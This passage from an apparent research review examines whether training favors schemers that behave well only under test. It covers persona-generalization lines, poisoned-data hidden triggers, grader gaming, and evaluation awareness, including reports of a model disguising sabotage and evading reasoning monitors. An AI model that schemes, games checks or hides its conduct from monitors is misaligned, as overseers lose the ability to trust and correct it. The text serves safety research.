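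*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, as shortcuts can.

The choice of test data may explain why such reversals seem rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test that exposes shortcuts should not produce a strong rising line, yet most leading benchmarks do. A line for a whole test set can also hide exceptions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the line did not hold for some groups of related examples within widely used test sets.

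### A line for personas

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for similar lines in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 14 billion weights on answers from either an unsafe persona, which gave dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, or a sycophantic one, which agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine.

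The researchers varied the learning rate and other settings, so some models barely picked up the persona and others showed it in almost every answer. Another language model judged how often the persona appeared in the training domain and in other domains, such as cooking, home repair and cybersecurity. For each pair of domains, they fitted the formula

probit(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the training domain)

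The slope β measures how closely the other domain follows the training domain. The intercept α is the probit of the other domain's rate when the training domain's rate is 50%.

When the results from all five models were pooled, the line fitted well for each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis, with an R² of at least 0.9, even though one of the models, Falcon Mamba, isn't a transformer.

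An evaluator must predict the behavior of a model that was not used to fit the line, which is harder. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophantic behavior and 0.67 for unsafe behavior. In 7 of 50 tests on unsafe behavior, the line did worse than always guessing the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that gives unsafe advice half the time from one that rarely does, but not to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 5%.

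OLMo-3-7B behaved quite differently from the other four models on one pair of domains. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, while theirs were between 0.39 and 0.66. A line based on those four would have overestimated how much OLMo-3-7B's unsafe medical advice increased as its sports advice got worse.

### What changes the slope

Restricting how much training could change the model did little to keep a new behavior within its domain when Mukherjee and colleagues tested two methods on one Qwen model. One was weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights toward zero. The other was low-rank training, which lets each weight matrix change only by a combination of a limited number of simple patterns. Across a range of settings for both methods, the slope for any given domain varied by at most 0.13. The restrictions reduced unsafe answers in other domains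 mainly by reducing them in the training domain too, which moved the model along the same line.

A likely reason is that both methods still allow changes in every layer. A minimal change to a single matrix can cause emergent misalignment, so even a tight limit on the form of the change can still allow it.

The choice of layers did change the slope. When the researchers trained only the first three layers on bad medical advice, the slope for home repair was 0.63. When they trained only the last three, it was 0.37. They also compared pairs of models with nearly the same rate of unsafe answers in the training domain. Where that rate was at least 50%, the model with its last layers trained gave fewer unsafe answers in other domains in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. Two models with the same test result can therefore have very different failure rates elsewhere.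 But for the sycophantic persona, the choice of layers made little difference, and the rates were about equal in all domains.

Nobody knows why the layers matter for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest certain layers may be better suited to features that affect behavior broadly. But when they pushed the model's internal activity toward the unsafe persona one layer at a time, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

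### Small failure rates

A shallow slope is a problem for safety because developers want failures to be very rare. On an illustrative line with an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.5, a 10% failure rate in the tested domain has a probit of −1.28. Half of that is −0.64, and subtracting 0.5 gives −1.14, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 13% in the untested domain.

| Failure rate in the tested domain | Its probit | Probit for the untested domain | Failure rate in the untested domain |
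|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.14 | 13% |
| 1% | −2.33 | −1.66 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | −3.09 | −2.05 | 2.0% |
| 0.001% | −4.26 | −2.63 | 0.4% |

Cutting the tested failure rate a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, cuts the untested rate only about sixfold. To bring the untested rate down to 0.1%, developers would have to reduce the tested rate to about one in nine million.

But there is no evidence that the lines stay straight at rates that low. Mukherjee and colleagues tested models on between 85 and 396 prompts per domain. Zero has no finite probit, so they added 0.5 to every failure count and 1 to every prompt count. A model with no failures on 256 prompts therefore counted as having a failure rate of 0.5/257, or about 0.2%. These data can't distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one in a million, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations.

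The models with low rates also differed from a finished, safe model because researchers had trained them to misbehave, but too weakly for the behavior to take hold. The remaining failures of a safety-trained model could have other causes and spread differently. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, fine-tuning on good behavior in one area, such as privacy, made four models misbehave more in that area. With few exceptions, this misbehavior didn't spread to other areas, whereas misbehavior caused by training on bad advice does.

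The measured rate also depends on the judge's criteria. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and home repair, 25.4% were unsafe by the criteria that Mukherjee and colleagues used, but only 4.3% were unsafe by those from the original work on emergent misalignment. The results fell close to a line under either set of criteria, but an evaluator can't apply a line based on one set to test results judged by the other.

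Researchers can estimate rare failures within a single domain. A model that refuses a request in a test may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each request and found that the highest chance in a set grows predictably with the number of requests. They used the ten highest values among 900 requests to forecast the highest among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method could help check whether the persona lines continue toward zero, but it can't replace them because it assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests.

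### The untested domain needs data first

Each pair of domains has its own slope and intercept, which researchers can find only by testing other models in both domains. The "untested" domain therefore has to be one where they have already tested other models. If they can't safely stage a situation for any model, they can't fit a line for it.

Testing the model in a third domain doesn't solve this. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge how one sentence logically relates to another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same kind of task. When a model did better on one unfamiliar dataset than expected from its score on familiar data, it sometimes did better than expected on another too, and sometimes worse. The same two datasets could give opposite results for different models. One model scored 86.0%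 on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7%, about chance, on another.

A line can also fail if developers train away the failures they find in the tested domain. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a single domain, but developers can add good examples wherever they find a problem in testing. The resulting model could resemble the one that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mixture of good and bad data, which looked safe on the usual questions but not when those questions were put in a Python template.

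A model that reacts to being tested could have a similar gap between its behavior in tests and in use. It might not fall on a line fitted to models that behave the same way in both. Running more tests that it recognizes as tests would not reveal the difference.

### Simplicity or only a stable bias?

The shared lines are evidence that training affects different models in similar ways, but not that it favors simple functions. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) proves that accuracies lie close to a line if the more accurate models get right nearly everything that the less accurate ones get right, and the change between domains is not too large.

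Mania and Sra checked the first condition on 66 image classifiers. In 76% of pairs, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 5% of images. They also show that if models made their mistakes independently, three with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could end up with 65%, 57% and 83% after a change of realistic size, which is far from a linear trend. The proof requires the models to make similar mistakes but doesn't require their functions to be simple.

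Miller and colleagues' results also suggest that simplicity isn't necessary for the linear relationship. Some of their classifiers store the training images and label a new image by looking up the most similar ones, instead of learning a compact rule. These classifiers fell on the same lines as deep networks.

The persona results may still involve simplicity, because a broad change of persona could be simpler than a change confined to one subject. But Mukherjee and colleagues didn't measure how simple either change was. The five models could also fall on the same line because they learned similar personas from similar text. An evaluator can use a line without knowing which explanation is right, but will then struggle to predict which models will depart from it, as OLMo did.

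## Is behaving well only under test simpler than behaving well everywhere?

A rule for behaving well only under test is longer than a rule for behaving well everywhere, because it adds a condition to the safe rule. That is why, in the earlier example of rules that pass the same tests, each rule with a test-like cue took 12 bits more than rule A. But a model could behave well only under test without storing any rule about tests. A schemer, which is a model that behaves well in training and tests as a means to some other goal, could store only that goal and work out from its knowledge of the world that behaving well under test would serve that goal. Researchers disagree about whether a schemer would be simpler than a model with the goal its developers intended, and about how much that would matter.

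### The case that schemers are simpler

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that training favors schemers by default. He assumes that developers have trained the model in such varied situations that it can do well only by understanding exactly what they want. A shortcut like running past the coin no longer works, because the developers have moved the coin. The models that still do well all understand what the developers want, but they differ in why they do it. Hubinger borrows a comparison with people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to avoid hell.

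Hubinger compares the lengths of these models by dividing each into knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. Every model needs the same knowledge and procedure, so only the goals differ in length. A model like Jesus has to store everything the developers want. A model like Luther has to store a way of finding out what they want, which is shorter but easy to get slightly wrong. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees, for example, will usually follow its mother, but it may follow a person. A model like Pascal can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever. It can work out that it should do what the developers want, because a model they reject or retrain won't collect many coins. If the developers' wishes become more complicated, the models like Jesus and Luther get longer, but the model like Pascal doesn't.

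Hubinger therefore worries most about training models toward complicated aims, such as human approval. He guesses that pretraining alone won't produce schemers, because predicting text is a simple aim. He also doubts that developers could fix a schemer by training it on the cases where they caught it misbehaving, since the smallest change that fits the new data may be to misbehave more cautiously.

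Hubinger explains in a reply to Belrose and Pope that the argument can work even if every schemer's goal is longer than the intended one. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits and a schemer's goal takes 25, with 10 to make it long-term and 15 to specify what it is about. If each bit halves a goal's probability, any particular schemer is 1/32 as likely as the intended model. But there are 2^15 = 32,768 ways to fill in the last 15 bits, and all of them lead to good behavior in training. Together, the schemers are 1,024 times as likely as the intended model. The numbers are invented, and Hubinger accepts that someone could dispute the underlying assumption that making a goal long-term takes fewer bits than specifying the intended goal.

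### What it costs to have a goal

The most careful examination of this argument is in *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith. He points out that people mean different things by "simple". Hubinger means how long the network's algorithm would be if someone rewrote it in a programming language such as Python, so his measure depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters (weights) that the network uses for the algorithm, because the number of parameters available in training is actually limited.

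Other people call a hypothesis simple when they only mean it is probable. If a town has a thousand possible murderers, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". In this sense, "training produced a schemer" could be a simple hypothesis even if every schemer were a complicated model. In the example with 32,768 schemers, each schemer's goal was longer than the intended goal.

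Carlsmith then estimates how much capacity a schemer could save. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, so leaving one out would save about a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer needs the concept of honesty in its knowledge of the world to imitate an honest model, so it can't leave the concept out.

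So we should count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into its goal. Carlsmith's example is wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. It may take more parameters to represent than pleasure does, but once a model has both concepts, pursuing wabi-sabi needn't take more than pursuing pleasure.

Some concepts might still be easier to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts, with pleasure at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Writing 15 in binary takes 4 bits, while writing 125,355 takes 17. If the intended goal were at position 12,634 and some goal that leads to scheming were among the first hundred, the schemer would be simpler. Carlsmith considers this probably the best form of the simplicity argument, although he distrusts the picture of a list.

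It also gives him a rough limit on the advantage. If a model had 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a different 50-bit string could label each one. An efficient labeling therefore needs at most 50 bits on average. If the intended goal has a label of average length, even a schemer whose goal needed no bits to specify would save only about 50 bits.

### Are 50 bits a lot?

If each bit takes one parameter, 50 bits take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith thinks the most plausible reason training would favor simplicity is that simpler algorithms free up parameters, which can then improve performance. If that is the only reason, saving 50 bits could hardly affect which model comes out of training.

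If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, a schemer, which behaves well only under test, is 2^50, or about 10^15, times as likely as a model that behaves well everywhere if its description is 50 bits shorter. Random small networks roughly followed this pattern for the whole functions they computed. No one has shown that it holds for goals in a pretrained language model, and Carlsmith declines to assume it. A 50-bit difference could therefore be negligible or decisive, depending on how the bias works.

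The table shows how much a schemer would gain from a given saving if the bias were weaker. Hubinger himself says that the gap between schemers and intended models could be 10 bits, which might be fairly easy to overcome, or 10,000, which might require a fundamentally different way of training.

| Bits needed to halve the probability | Advantage from saving 10 bits | From saving 50 bits | From saving 10,000 bits |
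|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10^15 times | 10^3010 times |
| 10 | 2 times | 32 times | 10^301 times |
| 100 | 1.07 times | 1.4 times | 10^30 times |

The figure of 50 bits also assumes that the intended goal is a single concept. A goal such as following instructions helpfully, honestly and harmlessly may combine many concepts, and ten of them would need up to 500 bits. If every concept had a label of exactly 50 bits, all single-concept goals would be equally long, and the number of goals of each kind would matter instead. For example, if half of all concepts led to scheming when they became goals, there would be 2^49 schemers for one intended model. Schemers would then have almost the same advantage as before, provided that each bit halves the probability.

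Carlsmith has other reasons for doubt. If training strongly favored the simplest long-term goal, then training focused entirely on gold coins could produce a model whose goal is to maximize hydrogen, which he finds hard to believe. Concepts that mattered during training might well be easier to turn into goals, but this would favor the intended goal at least as much as most schemers' goals. Strong pressure toward simpler goals could also remove the motive for scheming, since a model gains nothing by protecting its goal if training will replace it anyway.

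Carlsmith adds that the usual explanation for the simplicity bias may not extend to goals. Networks that favor simple patterns predict well, perhaps because patterns in the world are often simple. But a goal isn't a prediction, so a simple goal is no more accurate than a complicated one. He still thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, but the difference may be very small.

### Does counting goals prove too much?

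Belrose and Pope reject the argument from the number of possible goals altogether. Trained networks generalize, even though almost every function that fits a small set of addition problems gets other sums wrong. Wider networks also usually generalize better, although counting functions would lead us to expect the opposite, because larger networks can compute more functions that fail on new inputs.

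Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favor one. The principle works for the six faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But applying it to every angle at which a die could come to rest wrongly predicts that dice will often balance on a corner. As with Bertrand's chords, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

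In a comment on their essay, Carlsmith replies with the example of Bob, who ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Nobody thinks Bob chose at random, but without knowing his tastes, it seems reasonable to take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing in a city with many more movie theaters than golf courses. Counting would have wrongly suggested a movie, but that is little evidence of what he likes to eat. Similarly, the failure of counting to predict how networks generalize would be evidence against scheming only if whatever makes networks generalize also makes them avoid scheming.

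Carlsmith doesn't accept the strict form of the counting argument either. He points out that most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but people can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. He imagines that there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

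But the steps can do this only if something in training favors the other goal. A schemer that behaves perfectly in training gets the same reward as the intended model, so reward can't separate them unless scheming has some drawback. Carlsmith is left with what he calls a hazy counting argument. Because so many goals could lead to scheming, he thinks it deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

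Hubinger replies that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. A network that memorizes its training data needs many bits to store the answers. A network that learns a short rule can leave most of its memory free, and each way of filling the unused memory gives another network that follows the same rule. By this count, networks that generalize outnumber those that memorize. Hubinger sees this as a reason to worry, because scheming could also be a short strategy that produces a lot of good behavior.

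Belrose answers that this way of counting builds in a strong preference for short programs, and she sees no reason to expect results about idealized computers to apply to neural networks. The theorem by Madhow and Wang, described earlier, supports Hubinger's claim that simple functions occupy more of the possible weight settings. But the theorem is about the functions a network computes, and no one has counted the weight settings that would give a language model one goal or another. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise objects that counting arguments are invalid without evidence about the prior of neural networks.

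### Is there a goal to count?

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate goal that could vary while everything else stayed the same. A network trained as a whole for one task usually does better than one assembled from reusable parts, so training is unlikely to keep a goal separate from the skills that serve it. In their view, a network learns many context-specific habits, and people describe some of the resulting behavior as pursuing a goal.

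They argue that even an explicit internal goal may not govern a system's behavior. Their example is a hospital program that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, then uses a classifier to pick the plan rated least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the program considered vastly more plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It wouldn't start plotting to prevent lawsuits.

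Carlsmith replies that people do have goals that explain what they do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will help. He agrees that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a loose sense, but he doesn't think this objection applies to a model that plans as people do. Which behavior is simpler therefore depends on how the model works inside. In a model made up of separate habits, behaving well only under test would have to be one of those habits or a condition attached to many of them, so it takes longer to specify than behaving well everywhere.

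### Would a sudden turn be too complex?

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks make schemers less likely. They argue that a schemer's behavior would change sharply in response to a subtle cue, which makes it a high-frequency function, the kind that networks learn late and with difficulty.

This argument depends on how we measure a change in the input. The sentence "the patient is allergic to penicillin" differs by one word from "the patient is not allergic to penicillin", and a useful medical model has to respond to them very differently. Language models learn many functions like this because training gives them internal features that represent what a text means, and two texts that look alike can be far apart in those features.

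A function can change abruptly with a model's raw inputs but smoothly with the concepts the model has learned. Suppose a model has an internal feature that is close to 1 when a situation looks like a test and close to 0 when it doesn't. Behaving well only when the feature is above 0.5 requires a single threshold on that feature, even if many different words and details can change its value. The experiments on spectral bias mostly measured how functions change with raw inputs, so they provide little evidence about whether such a threshold would be hard to learn.

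Belrose and Pope's argument still partly works against a plain conditional policy of behaving well only when the network detects a test. If every training situation looks like a test, the feature that detects tests stays close to 1, and training doesn't reward the network for connecting it to behavior. A rule that ignores the feature fits just as well and is shorter. Unless something else causes the connection to form, a simplicity bias would favor behaving well everywhere.

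A schemer wouldn't need that connection in advance, because its planning would produce it. Carlsmith makes a related point in his comment that a schemer pursues the same goal in training and in use, so in that sense it does the same thing in both. Similarly, a route planner always looks for the fastest route, but closing one bridge can change its whole output. Whether the bias toward gradual change counts against schemers therefore depends on whether it applies to a network's outputs or to the procedure that produces them.

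Belrose and Pope also point out that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to carry out. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a schemer could work out its whole strategy in one pass through the network. The objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since each written step can build on earlier ones. People can read that reasoning, although Hubinger warns that a schemer could write whatever would reassure them.

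### The cost of working it out each time

A schemer needs less description because it does more computation. It uses its goal and its knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want it to do each time, instead of storing this. Similarly, someone who can multiply saves memory by not learning the multiplication table, but has to calculate each answer.

Carlsmith thinks the main argument against schemers, among those that compare finished models, is that schemers have to do extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that good behavior serves its goal and watch for chances to act differently, while a model with the intended goal can go straight to the task. He thinks this extra reasoning probably matters more than any advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal.

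Suppose the extra reasoning takes 1% of a trillion-parameter model's computation. If each parameter contributes equally to that computation, the reasoning uses the equivalent of 10 billion parameters, or 200 million times the 50 that the schemer saved. So if training favors models that use less capacity, it seems to disfavor scheming.

A different way of combining length and computation gives the opposite answer. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits, so doubling the running time adds as much as one extra bit of length. Running 1% longer adds only 0.014 bits, far less than the 50 bits saved. The size of this penalty, like the size of the saving, depends on a property of training that no one has measured.

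Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doesn't expect this to stop training from producing them. He argues that developers build larger models so that they can do more computation. He also cites a translation experiment in which networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. He concludes that selecting for the least computation makes models generalize badly, so developers will move away from it. The experiment is indirect evidence, because larger networks have more parameters as well as more computation. It also involves strong pressure for speed, whereas a slight disadvantage in speed might decide between two models that otherwise do equally well.

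Solomonoff induction is an extreme case because it ignores running time. Paul Christiano has argued that its prior, often called the universal prior, might favor manipulative predictors. Xu (2020) sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of these. If they realized that someone was using the universal prior to make decisions, they could have an incentive to make their universe output correct predictions for a while and then misleading ones. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* replies that no program can compute the universal prior, so strictly speaking the beings could neither use it nor simulate anyone who did. Another objection is that a sound method of prediction would take such beings seriously only if we should too. Wyeth (2025) once found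 this convincing but has partly changed his mind, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The malign prior argument has little bearing on trained networks, which have a fixed amount of computation and couldn't simulate a universe for long enough for intelligent beings to evolve.

### Schemers and their other rivals

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (late 2025) compares schemers with more than just the intended model. It considers three kinds of model that could get the highest reward in training. Fitness-seekers aim for reward itself or something close to it, such as being the version that people end up using. Schemers want influence to serve a later goal. The third kind has a mix of narrower motives, such as passing the test cases in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversations.

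Hubinger assumed that the reward matched the developers' wishes, but it may not. If breaking an instruction sometimes earns more reward, the intended model, which always follows instructions, scores lower than all three models, however simple its goal is.

The biases discussed in this section favor different kinds of models. A preference for simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers over patchworks, because a single motive can cover every situation. Counting the possible goals favors schemers over fitness-seekers, because many long-term goals lead to scheming. A preference for speed favors patchworks, because a habit needs no planning. The paper doesn't put numbers on these effects, so it can't establish which is strongest. It also predicts that models will stay closer to their pretrained behavior than selection for reward alone would suggest, because many strategies that would earn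 more reward never come up in training.

An evaluator can test for some of these motives but not others. For example, developers could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward would accept, even if it knew the developers would then retrain it. A schemer and a model with the intended goal would both have reason to refuse.

The paper also describes how training could remove scheming by simplifying the model. During training, a schemer may never need to do anything except pursue reward. The parts of the network that would determine when to stop pursuing it are then useless, and training could let them decay until the model pursues reward for its own sake.

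Hubinger cites some evidence against this in his exchange with Belrose and Pope. He and his colleagues had trained models to reason deceptively and to misbehave after a hidden trigger. Later safety training tended to remove the deception from small models but not from large ones. A critic replied that the result shows how hard it is to remove behavior that researchers put in, which may be quite different from deception that a model works out from a goal of its own. That seems right, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether ordinary training would produce a schemer.

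*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from 2026, adds that models may change their motives by reflecting on them, and that this could matter more than anything in training. Groups of AI systems that share memories could also influence one another's motives during use, much as culture shapes people's motives. In either case, even a complete account of what training favors would not be enough to predict how a model behaves later.

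### What each side would have to measure

To support Hubinger's argument, researchers would have to measure how many bits it takes to give a pretrained model a long-term goal and how many it takes to give it the intended one. They could train copies of the model to pursue each goal and compare the smallest weight changes that succeed, as suggested earlier for safety rules. A difference of thousands of bits would count against Carlsmith's estimate, while finding that the intended goal takes as few bits as any other would count against Hubinger's argument.

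Researchers would also have to find out how strongly training responds to such differences. They could choose pairs of harmless goals that lead to the same behavior in training, such as collecting gold coins and collecting anything yellow, and that differ in complexity by a known number of bits. They could then repeat the training many times from the same pretrained model and count how often each goal appears. If a 10-bit difference produced odds of about 1,000 to 1, the first row of the table would apply. If the odds were about even, a 50-bit difference would hardly matter.

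To test the argument from computation, researchers could measure how much reward a model loses by scheming. They could deliberately train one model to scheme and another with the same abilities to pursue the intended goal directly, then compare their scores and the length of their reasoning on the same tasks. If the schemer consistently scored lower, gradient descent could select against scheming. If the scores were equal, the need for extra reasoning would offer little protection against scheming, at least in models of that size.

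Belrose and Pope would need to show that networks favor behavior that changes gradually with learned concepts as well as with raw inputs. Researchers could train a model on data in which one concept never varies, then vary it and see whether the model's behavior stays the same. They would need to test both models that follow habits and models trained to plan toward long-term goals, because testing only the first kind would leave schemers untested.

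## When do trained models behave differently under test than in use?

A model is likely to learn a conditional policy when its training data reward different behavior depending on a cue that the model can already represent. Stating the condition takes extra bits but improves the fit. Under the compression accounting that Marty and colleagues applied to shortcuts, if the condition takes 12 bits and omitting it adds 0.01 bits per training example, including it makes the total description shorter after 1,200 examples.

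Developers could accidentally train a model to behave differently under test than in use. Suppose they train it on coding tasks with an automatic grader that misses some cheating, and also on staged scenarios that tempt it to cheat and penalize it for doing so. The rule "cheat unless this looks like a test of honesty" would earn more reward than always being honest, which loses reward on the coding tasks, or always cheating, which loses reward in the scenarios. The rule is also simple for a model whose pretraining data included text about AI evaluations.

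### Clean data can bring out a hidden trigger

In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues show how much a contrast in the data can matter. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy's outputs even when those outputs have no visible connection to the trait. The fine-tuned model never answered in German.

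They repeated the training with the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. Adding this harmless data made the name Michael a hidden trigger. The model answered ordinary questions in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

The extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training for just as long on the original 5,000 lists produced no German. Using twenty times as many lists from the German-speaking copy produced a German rate of at most 4%. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from that copy, and was zero when all or none did.

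Clarke and colleagues call the examples linked to the trait "poisoned" and the others "clean". In an experiment more relevant to safety, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under an instruction that asked it only to pass. A model trained on these alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before this training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, with normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. (These figures come from the worst point in each training run.) Under the normal instruction, the rate was only 4.5%, so a safety evaluation that used that instruction would have missed the change.

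A developer who tried training on the suspicious examples alone would also have missed the problem. In the earlier experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, bad data made a model misaligned and good data limited where the misalignment showed, whereas here the bad data had little effect until the good data was added.

### Is this the simplicity bias at work?

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model in which training fits the data while changing the original network as little as possible. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training could link German to either. The task affects the network's internal activity much more than a single name does. If the task's effect were ten times as large as the name's, linking German to the task would take a change one-tenth the size. The penalty grows with the square of the change,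 so the penalty would be one-hundredth as large.

Training on poisoned lists alone therefore links German mostly to the number task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, so they rule out that link and leave the name as the explanation. For a conversation that mentions the name, the predicted strength of the trait is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

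where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly the penalty resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 3%.

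The researchers chose those constants for illustration, so the close match with 72% is not evidence. But the prediction about unrelated data could have failed, and it held in the German experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate to zero. The results were less clear in the experiment on gaming the grader, where general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, between the 6.7% for poisoned data alone and the 15.7% for closely matched clean data.

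This is an inductive bias toward small changes. It resembles the simplicity bias, and small changes often have short descriptions, but nobody measured the description length of either rule. The training method also mattered, since the model in the German experiment never learned the trigger when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of a common variant that adapts its step sizes. The statistical model also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the trigger from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones. The experiments covered only two small language models and a digit classifier, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown.

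The result gives evaluators a reason not to assume that a bias toward small or simple changes works against conditional policies, because that bias favored the unconditional link only until the data ruled that link out.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The cues that matter most to an evaluator are those that show a model it is being tested. A model's ability to recognize this is called evaluation awareness. Researchers can look for it in the reasoning the model writes while it works, ask the model afterward what the task was for, or examine the model's internal activity.

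These methods can give very different results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applied two of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but identified the task as an alignment test 45% of the time when asked afterward about its purpose. The question may have prompted that answer, or the model may have already detected a possible test without writing so in its reasoning.

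A model's own account of its work isn't always reliable either. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. In 65% of cases, Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, reasoned about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. The rate for two other models was 5–8%.

Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's suspicion of being tested to a specific choice it made.

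| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The trend also appears at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

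An evaluator who knows how often a model suspects a test still doesn't know how the suspicion changes its behavior. The model might behave better because it thinks someone is judging it, or worse because it thinks nothing it does is real. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of this effect.

### What one added sentence did

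Researchers can measure this effect by changing only the information in the prompt about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to elicit cheating. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it.

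So the sentence about the test changed Fable 5.2's behavior but hardly changed Fable 5.1's. An evaluator who ran only the version with that sentence would have measured a far greater improvement between the models than one who ran only the version without it. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the sentence, so some of the improvement may be real.

peralice calls the work tentative. It took a couple of days and compared one change to one task, which peralice had chosen because it seemed especially telling. The sentence may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted, since a person who reads that a task measures behavior might reasonably conclude that honesty matters more than the score. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare it with a sentence that asks for honest work without mentioning a test.

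### Did newer models behave better or recognize the test?

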